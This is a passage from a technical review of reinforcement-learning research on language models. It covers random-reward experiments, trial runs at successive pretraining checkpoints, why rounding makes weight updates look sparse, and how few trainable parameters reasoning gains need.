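The strongest evidence against the clipping explanation is that some runs improve without clipping. Clipping alone also cannot explain the AIME results, because a stronger habit of reasoning in code should help with both years' exams. Memorization best explains the difference between the two years' results, but it cannot account for the improvement on newly generated problems that Mao and colleagues saw in OLMo 2. Shao and colleagues add that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when they change the numbers in familiar benchmark questions, so it cannot be relying only on stored answers.

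Model strength fits the results for the widest range of models, yet the Instruct versions of Qwen are stronger than the base models and hardly improve with random rewards. They may have too little left to gain, but in that case the gains depend on the gap between a model's usual score and the best it can do, which strength alone does not measure. This gap is unusually large for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and changing the prompt raises its score almost as much as random rewards do. When a model starts so far below its best, random updates can raise its score in many ways, especially if they move it away from a badly fitting template. None of the studies tests this possibility directly, though it would explain why the outcome varies so much between seeds and setups.

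The clipping and contamination accounts are also partly compatible, because clipping could explain how random rewards push the model in a consistent direction and contamination what it then produces more often. Both could be partly right on MATH-500, where the model can reach a correct answer by using code, recalling the answer from memory or just finishing its response.

Gupta and Joshi treat the dispute as open because the studies differ enough in prompts, clipping and models to matter. Shao and colleagues mainly used Alibaba's default prompt, while the Columbia team used the default prompt of a different training package. The Fudan team measured its baselines with and without the chat template and got very different scores. Some runs removed clipping by deleting a line of code, and others by making an eighth as many updates. The training problems came from DeepScaleR, MATH, past AIME exams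 or an arithmetic generator. Separating the explanations would require training the same models from their best prompts, with and without clipping, for the same number of updates and over many seeds, then testing them on old and new competition problems.

Until then, a single random-reward run is a poor control for a new training method, because another seed might have given a very different score. Random rewards also make the training log useless for detecting changes in the model, because the average reward from a fair coin stays near 0.5 whether the model's MATH-500 score rises by 20 points, stays flat or falls.

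## The same random-reward test at successive stages of pretraining

The experiments so far mostly started from finished base models. In September 2026, Mao and colleagues reported running the same short training at successive points in a model's pretraining, once with correct rewards and once with rewards decided by coin toss. They wanted to learn whether a model's response to training shows something its current score does not.

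Mao and colleagues mainly used the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, because its developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. The model first trained on 3,896 billion tokens, mostly web text, and then went through mid-training, a shorter phase on selected, more task-focused data. Mao and colleagues took 25 checkpoints from the first phase and 12 from mid-training.

Each model was trained on 800 arithmetic word problems generated from templates and tested on another 200. A run had 500 steps, and in each step the model wrote four responses to one problem, for a total of 2,000 rollouts. Shao and colleagues used more rollouts than that in two training steps. The runs trained only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a model while its original weights stay frozen. Each checkpoint had four runs with correct rewards and eight with random rewards, each with a different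 random seed.

### Three stages

The table gives test accuracy at eight of the 37 checkpoints, before training and after 500 steps.

| Tokens of training so far | Before | Correct rewards, mean | Correct rewards, best of 4 | Random rewards, mean | Random rewards, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 462 billion | 3.5 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 839 billion | 3.5 | 31.1 | 55.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
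| 3,896 billion | 2.5 | 82.0 | 90.5 | 6.8 | 13.0 |
| 5 billion into mid-training | 13.5 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 40.3 | 77.5 |
| 13 billion into mid-training | 19.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 7.3 | 20.0 |
| 21 billion into mid-training | 26.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 39.3 | 89.5 |
| 50 billion into mid-training | 20.5 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 13.8 | 23.5 |

Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards help, and Mao and colleagues call the model dormant. They call it receptive later, when correct rewards produce large gains but random rewards still do little. In mid-training they call it autodidactic, or self-taught, because some runs with random rewards also reach high scores.

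The move from dormant to receptive is large but uneven. With correct rewards, the best run reached 72.5% at 1,259 billion tokens, 19.5% at 1,469 billion, and 60.5% at 1,678 billion. Random rewards work less reliably in the third stage than its name suggests. Across all 96 random-reward runs in mid-training, the average gain was only 3.7 points, and the average score fell at four of the 12 checkpoints. Results did change in mid-training, though, since 15 of those runs ended at 50% or higher and none of the 200 earlier random-reward runs did.

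The timing also depends on the task. On questions about invented facts given in the prompt, training with correct rewards raised the 462-billion-token checkpoint's score from 3.0% to 97.5%, while its best arithmetic run reached 8.5%. On Python programming problems, consistent gains appeared only in mid-training. The same checkpoint can therefore be at the dormant stage on one task and the receptive stage on another.

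### Equal scores, unequal gains

Before reinforcement learning, the checkpoints at 462, 839 and 3,880 billion tokens all solve 3.5% of the test problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the four runs from the first checkpoint solved between 3.5% and 8.5%, the four from the second between 16.5% and 55.0%, and those from the third between 79.0% and 90.0%. A developer who tested these three checkpoints only before that training would have seen no progress over 3.4 trillion tokens of pretraining.

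Both checkpoints in the first pair averaged 3.0% after training with random rewards, so the most important finding for measurement comes from ordinary training with correct rewards.

This comparison also depends on what the 3.5% score measures. Before reinforcement learning, some models answer the question and then write a new one, and the grading program can take the answer to the wrong problem. When Mao and colleagues graded only the text before the next "Question:", the score of the checkpoint at 3,896 billion tokens rose from 2.5% to 41.5% without any reinforcement learning. They do not report this score for the two checkpoints at 3.5%, and a better test might have shown a difference between them.

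In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-weight model on 50 billion tokens and ran reinforcement learning with correct rewards on its checkpoints. Early checkpoints cannot reliably follow instructions, so the researchers put eight worked examples in the prompt when testing checkpoints before reinforcement learning. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k on this test generally had a higher pass@k after reinforcement learning.

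Other studies find that base scores are a poor guide to performance after further training. *No Second Run* (2026) used scores after light fine-tuning to judge whether the pretraining of a 30-billion-weight model was still working. These scores kept rising while base scores seemed to stagnate. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) finds only a weak correlation between traditional benchmark scores and performance after further training. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tests ways to predict which individual problems a new training run would improve. The gains of another trained checkpoint were a better predictor than any signal from the base model, with correlations of 0.37 against 0.28 on one base model and 0.28 against 0.16 on another. A short trial run thus seems to add information that base scores miss, though its advantage may shrink when the base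 test is good.

### Reachability

Mao and colleagues call what a short trial run measures reachability. It is the best expected score that training can attain from a checkpoint within a fixed budget, using a fixed set of procedures:

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A} \in \mathfrak{A}} \mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0; U))\big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting checkpoint, $B$ is the budget, and $\mathfrak{A}$ is the set of allowed procedures. $\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0; U)$ is the model that procedure $\mathcal{A}$ produces with random draws $U$, and $J$ is a model's score. The expectation averages the score over the random draws, and the supremum is the best such average across the allowed procedures. Subtracting $J(\theta_0)$ gives the attainable gain.

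Nobody can try every procedure, so an experiment with one gives only a lower bound. The definition also averages over seeds, so the figures to compare are the means, which are 5.3% at 462 billion tokens and 31.1% at 839 billion. The higher figures of 8.5% and 55% are each the best of four runs.

Random rewards address a long-standing concern about probing, which means training a small classifier on a model's internal signals to see what the model knows. The classifier learns from labelled answers, so it may learn the task itself. Random rewards carry no information about the correct answers. Mao and colleagues prove this by comparing two hypothetical runs with the same random draws but different answer checkers. Since neither run uses its checker, both produce the same responses, rewards and updates at every step. Any gain must then come from the model and its prompts.

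Picking the best run brings back some information about the correct answers, because it requires the answer key. Choosing one run out of eight conveys at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, but a single bit is enough to choose a very good model over a very bad one. Reporting the mean over all runs avoids this problem.

### Two checkpoints, identical rollouts and rewards

A later checkpoint might gain more from random rewards because it writes better responses to train on, as the model-strength account implies, or because it changes more when trained on the same responses. Mao and colleagues distinguished between these explanations with an offline experiment, which uses training responses written in advance.

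The researchers took the last checkpoint before mid-training and one from 5 billion tokens into it. Each checkpoint generated four responses to each of 500 problems. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on both sets of responses, using the same coin tosses and initial adapter weights for both checkpoints within each set. They repeated this 16 times with new responses and coin tosses. The training objective had no clipping, so clipping cannot explain any gains.

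| Who wrote the responses | Who trained on them | Score before | Mean gain | Largest gain | Runs gaining over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5 | +0.6 | +7.0 | 0 of 16 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5 | +4.5 | +66.5 | 3 of 16 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5 | +2.9 | +11.5 | 2 of 16 |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5 | +13.7 | +43.5 | 6 of 16 |

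The gain of 66.5 points came from a run that went from 13.5% to 80.0% on responses written by the weaker model. That run accounts for nearly all of its group's mean gain, since the other 15 runs gained 0.4 points on average. Nine of the 16 runs ended below their starting score.

One of the six statistical tests planned in advance remained significant after correction for multiple testing. With the earlier checkpoint's responses, the later checkpoint's score moved an average of 13.6 points in either direction, compared with 1.8 points for the earlier checkpoint. This is reasonable evidence that the later checkpoint changes more easily, and weaker evidence that it improves more.

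Scoring only the text before the next "Question:" complicates the comparison, because the earlier checkpoint then starts at 41.5% and the later one at 14.5%. Random rewards lowered the earlier checkpoint's average to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on the source of the responses, and raised the later one's to 38.4% or 39.3%, still below the earlier one's starting score. Mid-training may have given the model a way of answering that suits these problems badly, and random updates may sometimes disrupt it. Consistent with this, the share of the later checkpoint's responses with a marked final answer fell from 93.5% to about half. However, Mao and colleagues have not validated this scoring method.

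### Prompts made of random tokens

Even if random rewards carry no information about the answers, the prompts may still indicate what kind of task to attempt. To test this, Mao and colleagues trained the last mid-training checkpoint on five kinds of prompt and always tested it on real arithmetic problems. Four kinds kept an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and mark the final answer, while the fifth consisted only of random tokens.

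| Training prompt | Runs | Mean final score | Best final score | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and arithmetic problem | 32 | 14.0 | 78.0 | 3 | 15 |
| Instruction and arithmetic problem with its words shuffled | 16 | 15.6 | 55.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Instruction and unrelated question | 16 | 23.3 | 86.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5 | 68.5 | 4 | 8 |
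| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4 | 23.0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the unrelated questions raised the mean above the model's starting score of 20.5%. Real arithmetic problems gave the lowest mean and the most collapses. The clearest difference was how much the scores moved. With the instruction and random tokens, 16 of 32 runs changed by more than 10 points up or down, while none did without the instruction.

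Mao and colleagues infer that the instruction brings out useful behaviour that chance rewards can strengthen. A simpler explanation may be that the test problems carry the same instruction, so training with it directly changes the model's responses to them. Training without it changed the adapter weights by about as much, but perhaps in ways that don't affect answers to arithmetic problems. The two sets of random tokens also differed, because the one without an instruction left out digits and words such as "solve".

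Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) also find, in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, that the effect of random rewards depends on the prompts. Training on a narrow set of prompts can improve a model on the area they cover if it already tends to answer correctly, but training on a broad mix makes its output more random and its performance worse.

### Other models and supervised training

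Two other models went through the stages in a similar order, though neither showed all of them as clearly. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion weights, became receptive only at the last of four checkpoints, where correct rewards gave 54% and 78% and no random-reward run exceeded 7.5%. OLMo 3, with 7 billion weights, was receptive by the end of its first phase. Late in mid-training, its eight random-reward runs rose from 30.0% to an average of 47.7%, and the best reached 90.0%.

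That result seems to conflict with Clay and colleagues' statement that OLMo 3's scores do not artificially improve under random rewards. But the studies used different test problems, and a gain on template arithmetic may not carry over to standard benchmarks.

Mao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the random-token prompts, with eight runs for each kind. With the instruction, Qwen's final scores ranged from 0% to 91.5%, with a mean gain of 6.6 points. One Llama run ended at 64.0%, but Llama's mean score fell by 8.9 points. Without the instruction, no run of either model gained more than 10 points.

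Finally, the team compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. Full solutions became effective at earlier checkpoints, while solutions with all the numbers masked, which still show how to set out an answer, worked best at later ones. Supervised fine-tuning uses neither clipping nor group advantages, so the similar pattern suggests that the stages are not specific to GRPO. The evidence is thin, because results for individual seeds are missing and the team had to read the scores off an old figure.

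### The best run and the typical run

The best run shows that some sequence of updates can take the checkpoint to a given score within the budget, which is useful for judging what a model could become. It is little evidence of how often training reaches that score. The best score also tends to rise with the number of runs, so the best of eight random-reward runs is hard to compare with the best of four correct-reward runs. Even if none of eight runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 37%.

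Results vary unusually widely with random rewards. Five billion tokens into mid-training, the eight runs ended between 2.5% and 77.5%, with a standard deviation of about 33 points. Repeated runs with correct rewards can agree closely. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three near-identical runs of an 8-billion-weight agent averaged between 20.2% and 21.8% on the main tests. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trains models to write code, the standard deviation over three seeds was at most about 1 point.

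But correct rewards also give erratic results when a model is only just able to learn a task. From 839 billion tokens to the end of OLMo 2's first phase, 65 of the 88 correct-reward runs ended above 50%, 21 ended at 20% or lower, and only two ended in between. Runs seem either to improve sharply within 500 steps or to stay low, so a checkpoint's best score depends partly on whether any of its four runs improved in that time. Bansal and colleagues also found that some seeds failed to improve in their earliest checkpoints. In one pair of runs from the same checkpoint, the training rewards were nearly identical, but one run improved substantially on the test and the other hardly at all.

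Gains from random rewards can also disappear. In mid-training, 35 of the 96 runs reached 50% in at least one of the tests held every 100 steps, but only 15 were at or above 50% at step 500. One run trained on unrelated questions went from 18.5% to 86.5% between steps 400 and 500. Another scored 86.0% at step 300 but finished at 22.5%, so testing only the final model would have missed its peak.

### Adapters, small tests and arithmetic

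The "dormant" label may partly reflect how little training the test used. Bansal and colleagues generated 16,384 rollouts per step and trained until scores stopped rising. In successful runs starting after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, their much smaller model improved from about 2% to 18% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. A fifth of its pretraining data was high-quality mathematics, so the two models are not directly comparable, but OLMo 2 at 34 billion tokens might also have responded to longer training. Training all the weights instead of LoRA adapters could also change the result, but Mao and colleagues did not test this.

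The size of the test matters mainly for the low scores. A score of 3.5% on 200 problems is seven correct answers, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.5% to 7%. The two checkpoints may not have been exactly equal before training, but this uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap after training.

The use of arithmetic problems is the more serious limitation. The training and test problems can share templates, so a model can do well by learning a few solution patterns. OLMo 2's mid-training data also included GSM8K's training problems and other material in the same style. The sudden response to random rewards may therefore reflect recent training on this kind of problem more than a general stage of development. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports the idea that such training matters. In its controlled experiments,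 reinforcement learning added most when pretraining had included some hard problems but not many, and less once the model had mastered the skills involved.

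## Few weights changed, and few weights trained

Mao and colleagues raised scores by more than 80 points at some checkpoints by training only small adapters. Other researchers have directly measured how little of a model has to change. Some train every weight and then count how many changed, while others limit in advance how many numbers training can adjust. Because large gains can come from small changes in the weights, a developer can't rely on the size of the change as an alarm.

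### What a finished run leaves unchanged

Mukherjee and colleagues found in May 2025 that reinforcement learning had changed only about 5 to 30% of the weights in ten published models, which were trained with seven different algorithms. Only four of the models had learned from rewards on answers they wrote during training, and between 14.0% and 31.5% of their weights had changed. The other six were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) or a related method, which uses a fixed collection of preferred and rejected answers.

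These counts are for weights stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and a weight counts as changed only if it moved by more than 0.00001. By the same measure, supervised fine-tuning changed 85 to 94% of the weights in the models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked.

Reinforcement learning changed a similar share of the weights in nearly every matrix in every layer, except in the normalization layers, which hardly changed. The matrices of changes had over 99% of the highest possible rank, so they altered the model in almost as many independent directions as their size allows.

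Different runs tended to change the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained one model twice with different random seeds, each run changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60.5% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. Even with a different seed, dataset and algorithm, the overlap was more than twice the chance level.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two runs, freezing every weight that the original run had left unchanged. One run used DPO, and the other used PRIME, an online method that also rewards intermediate steps. The restricted PRIME run scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the full run. The restricted DPO run averaged 41.9% on five tests, compared with 40.3% for the full run. These differences are too small to mean much, but freezing most of the model evidently did not hurt performance.

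The restricted and full runs also ended with similar weights. For PRIME, 90.5% of the weights matched to within 0.00001, and for DPO, 94.0% did. Much of this agreement is automatic, because the weights frozen in the restricted run keep their starting values in both runs. If the two runs changed the same share of weights as the published PRIME and DPO models (23.0% and 18.6%), only about 59% and 68% of the trained weights matched. At a tolerance of 0.0001, all the trained weights matched. The method does not save computing, because only a finished full run can identify which weights to train.

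The contrast with supervised fine-tuning depends partly on whose text the model learns from. Supervised training on correct answers the model had written left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left 6.8% to 7.7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping from a GRPO run made almost no difference to the share of unchanged weights.

### How rounding hides small changes

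Bfloat16 has 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps grow with the size of the number. A weight near 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, compared with about 0.0000076 near 0.001.

A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 misses some changes in small weights, because a weight near 0.001 can move to the next representable value and still count as unchanged. When Mukherjee and colleagues tightened the tolerance to 0.00000001, the unchanged share fell from 80.8% to 52.5% in a model trained with PPO and from 96.0% to 71.8% in one trained on preferences. In DeepSeek's mathematics model, the share barely changed, from 68.5% to 68.1%.

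In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead used a tolerance of 0.1% of the weight's size. Neighbouring bfloat16 values always differ by more than that, so this test detects every change in a stored weight. The table shows some of the public models they checked.

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised, mathematics and code | 0.6% |
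| Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO, mathematics | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Supervised, mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO, mathematics | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO, mathematics | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO, long run on mixed tasks | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO, mathematics | 91.7% |

Reinforcement learning still leaves far more weights unchanged than supervised training does. But the long training run on mixed tasks changed more than 60% of the weights, twice the highest share that Mukherjee and colleagues reported.

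Nearly all of the unchanged weights still receive gradients during training. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each update, yet about 99% keep the same bfloat16 value. They attribute this to rounding combined with the small learning rates used in reinforcement learning.

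Most RLVR runs use the optimizer Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical size, so a weight usually moves by about the learning rate $\eta$ at each update, however small its gradient is. Training software commonly adds up these moves in a 32-bit copy of the weights, which it rounds to bfloat16 whenever the model runs.

A weight that starts at a bfloat16 value near 0.02 changes only after its more precise copy has moved about 0.00006, which is half the distance to the next bfloat16 value. With the learning rate of 0.000001 that Zhu and colleagues used, this takes about 60 updates in the same direction, compared with about 4 for a weight near 0.001.

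A single update is generally too small to change weights above roughly $256\eta$. At Miahi and Belilovsky's learning rate of 0.000003, that threshold is about 0.00077. In the five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they checked, between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights were larger than this. The threshold alone therefore accounts for most of the 99% of weights that they observed staying unchanged. Some of the smaller weights also stay unchanged, because their successive updates cancel or because the precise copy is far from a rounding boundary.

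*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed the effect of precision by taking the same updates from a single GRPO run on a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model and counting how many weights changed in each number format.

| Number format | Weights changed by an average update |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| float16 | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| 8-bit | 0.07% |

Almost every weight changes in the higher-precision copy of the model, but in bfloat16 at least 98% of the weights stayed the same at each update. This result covers models from 8 billion to 671 billion weights and includes much larger models than most of the evidence on RLVR does.

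Raising the learning rate should make more of the changes visible, and Zhu and colleagues found that doing so largely removed the sparsity. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that most of the sparsity disappears when the weights are stored in 32 bits, although the model performs no better.

The sparsity still matters despite the rounding, because the model computes its answers with the rounded weights. Training moves nearly all the precise weights, but only a minority reach a new rounded value and so affect the output. A change hidden by rounding has no effect until later updates push the weight past a rounding boundary.

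### Why supervised training changes more weights

Rounding also applies to supervised training, so it alone cannot explain why supervised training changes so many more weights. Two other likely reasons are that supervised training uses higher learning rates and that its updates push each weight more consistently in one direction.

One of Zhu and colleagues' runs had 300 steps of four updates each. If all 1,200 updates moved a weight by 0.000001 in the same direction, the weight would move 0.0012, about ten times the gap between representable values near 0.02. If the directions were random, the weight would typically move only $\sqrt{1200} \times 0.000001 \approx 0.000035$. That is too little to change a weight that started near 0.02, but about nine times the movement required to change one near 0.001. A long run of updates in inconsistent directions would therefore change many small weights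 and leave most large ones where they started.

*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that gradients do point in less consistent directions in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. The researchers compared each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was 0.997 in supervised training and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning gradients must still have some direction in common, or the model would not learn, but this shared component is small compared with the variation between updates.

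Zhu and colleagues think that rounding reveals a pattern in which weights change, but doesn't cause it. They argue that each step of reinforcement learning changes the model's output only slightly, and that the structure of the pretrained model steers the resulting small updates away from its most influential weights. They compared which weights changed in five runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but used different data and algorithms. In the matrices of one layer, 55 to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37 to 47% expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes along particular rows and columns.

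Part of this overlap would arise from rounding alone, because the same small weights are the easiest to change in every run. To show that the model's structure matters, Zhu and colleagues rotated some of the matrices without changing the model's output. In those layers, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance. But a rotation also changes which weights are small, so rounding alone would produce the same result. The stripes are harder to explain by rounding, unless small weights cluster in particular rows and columns.

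Their training experiments have a similar problem. Training only the half of the weights they class as most influential worked worst, while training about 70% of the weights, chosen to favour small and less influential ones, closely matched full training. But the influential weights tend to be large, so they also need more updates before a change registers.

### A different optimizer, far fewer changed weights

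The number of changed weights also depends heavily on the optimizer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from each weight. Unlike Adam, it does not enlarge the updates of weights with small gradients, so rounding can hide more of these updates. SGD usually trains language models poorly, but in *Do We Need Adam?* it did about as well as AdamW in reinforcement learning.

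| Model and training tasks | Weights unchanged, AdamW | Weights unchanged, SGD | Mean score, AdamW | Mean score, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 91.30% | 99.99% | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 91.09% | 99.94% | 58.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 260 kinds of automatically generated task | 86.69% | 99.84% | 57.1 | 56.5 |

The scores are averages over six benchmarks, with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens. On Qwen3-8B, AdamW changed 8.7% of the weights, while SGD changed only about 0.01%, or roughly 800,000 weights. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SGD also changed far fewer weights than AdamW and had a higher average score, 29.6 against 27.6.

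SGD changed fewer weights than Adam, and its changes were also simpler. For Qwen3-8B, the study found that the number of independent directions accounting for 99% of the change was about 70% lower with SGD. The nearly full rank found in the 2025 study may therefore be due in large part to Adam.

These experiments used the fixed tolerance of 0.00001, so they may have missed some changes in small weights. They also compared two trained models with each other, which shows that the optimizers performed about equally but not how much either one improved the model. The Qwen3 models had already had extensive post-training, so any further gains may have been small. Differences of a point or two mean little because two of the six benchmarks each cover a single year of AIME.

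### Bits of information per episode

The number of weights that change in full training does not show how many trainable parameters the training needs. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) approached this question by estimating how much information the rewards contain. An episode (one rollout and its reward) supplies at most one bit, whereas a worked solution in supervised training supplies information at every token. For episodes thousands of tokens long, Thinking Machines estimates that reinforcement learning provides about a thousandth as much information per token as supervised training.

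One bit is an upper limit. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the average information in a reward is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when half the answers are correct, 0.81 when a quarter are and 0.08 when one in a hundred is. Late in the single-problem run, a step with 5 wrong answers among its 1,024 rollouts has $H \approx 0.045$, so its rewards carry at most about 46 bits, yet test scores were still rising.

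Thinking Machines compared this supply of information with the capacity of a LoRA adapter. The adapter adds to each of the model's matrices the product of two thin trainable matrices, whose width is the adapter's rank $r$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 trainable parameters, compared with about 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Across all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million parameters. A training run on roughly 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each supplies at most 320,000 bits, so even this smallest adapter should have more than enough capacity.

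The experiments agreed with the estimate. On MATH and GSM8K, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak performance as training all of Llama-3.1-8B's weights, to within the noise. Thinking Machines chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data included material meant to improve its mathematics, which makes it harder to measure what reinforcement learning adds. In a larger experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base with harder problems, LoRA adapters of different ranks and full training also made nearly identical progress. With both methods, the model learned to backtrack and check its own work. LoRA needed a learning rate about ten times as high as full training did, so comparing them at the same rate could have made LoRA look worse than it is.

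DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million episodes. If each episode supplies at most one bit, its training supplied at most about 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predicted that a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results, but did not test this.

The estimate limits how much a model can learn from the rewards about which answers are correct, but it puts no comparable limit on how much the model's behaviour can change. If a model can already solve problems in two ways, one bit of information could be enough to select the better one. Coin-toss rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score even though they gave no information about which answers were correct.

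### Thirteen trained parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trainable parameters much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, begins with a singular value decomposition of each frozen matrix $W$, which breaks it down into separate directions ordered by strength. It keeps the strongest two and trains only how to remix them:

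$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the two strongest directions and stay fixed, as do the $P_i$, which are small random matrices. Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$. Several weight matrices can share these numbers, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable parameter.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, using GRPO with correct rewards. Training 13 parameters raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%. Training a single parameter with reinforcement learning added about 4 points. For each update size, they tried seven learning rates and kept the best, averaging over three seeds.

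TinyLoRA's 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training on GSM8K used four rollouts per problem over three passes through the data, which produced 90,000 rewards carrying at most 90,000 bits. Thinking Machines argued that a rank-1 adapter has room for all the information the rewards provide. TinyLoRA has room for less than 0.25% of those 90,000 bits, so it cannot be storing lessons from individual problems. A few hundred bits must be enough to specify the useful change, given what the model already contains. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change, for example towards longer answers, which is a strong form of elicitation.

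They attribute the weakness of supervised training to the irrelevant detail the model has to learn. A worked solution does not indicate which of its features matter, so the model is trained to match all of them. A reward is a sparse signal, but over many samples the features that affect it stand out and the rest average out. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because the supervised runs used solutions the model had not written. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised training on a model's own answers changes far fewer weights, so such training might also work better when very few parameters are trained.

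The 15-point gain on GSM8K depends on a low starting score. In a second set of experiments, on harder problems, Morris and colleagues report a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same untrained model, taken from the SimpleRL-Zoo project. From there, training 13 parameters adds only 3.6 points, and the supervised runs, at 83% and 84%, score below the untrained model. About 12 of the 15 points therefore depend on how the untrained model was tested, as in the dispute over Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting scores.

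The harder benchmarks are stronger evidence. For these, Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 difficult problems. The average in the table covers GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

| Trained parameters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Six-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
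| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 60.0 | 54.6 |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 91.7 | 78.2 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters produces about 66% of the average gain from full training, and training 196 produces 87%. The scores for the untrained and fully trained models again come from SimpleRL-Zoo, so a difference in testing could affect the exact percentages. Such a difference is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 20 points on AMC, though that rise amounts to only about ten problems.

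Some models needed more parameters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which starts at 63.6% on MATH-500 in this comparison, scored 62.0% with 196 trained parameters and 74.8% with 392. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's average rose from 32.7 to 37.1 with 16 parameters and to 45.0 with 252, close to the 48.0 from full training. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer parameters to get close to their best performance. Morris and colleagues extrapolate that models with around a trillion weights might need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks, but they tested only much smaller models, and only on mathematics.

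Morris and colleagues estimate that Llama models need about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. With 100 trained parameters, Llama-3.2-3B reached 60% on GSM8K, compared with 74% for the Qwen model of the same size. A larger Llama model reached 85% with about 500 but barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. The evidence outside Qwen is therefore good for adapters with a few million parameters, moderate for a few hundred and weak for 13.

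TinyLoRA also complicates Zhu and colleagues' account of where reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. They found that full training avoids a weight matrix's strongest directions, and that an adapter designed to start from those directions did no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates. But TinyLoRA works only within the two strongest directions and still gets most of the gain, so useful changes evidently exist there too, even if full training tends to avoid them.

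Training few parameters is also different from changing few weights. TinyLoRA's parameters act on whole matrices, so adjusting one of them shifts nearly every weight in each matrix that uses it, at least before rounding. Nor do the weights have to move more slowly. In *How Low Can You Go* (2026), a later reimplementation of TinyLoRA, one update changes the trainable part of each matrix by about

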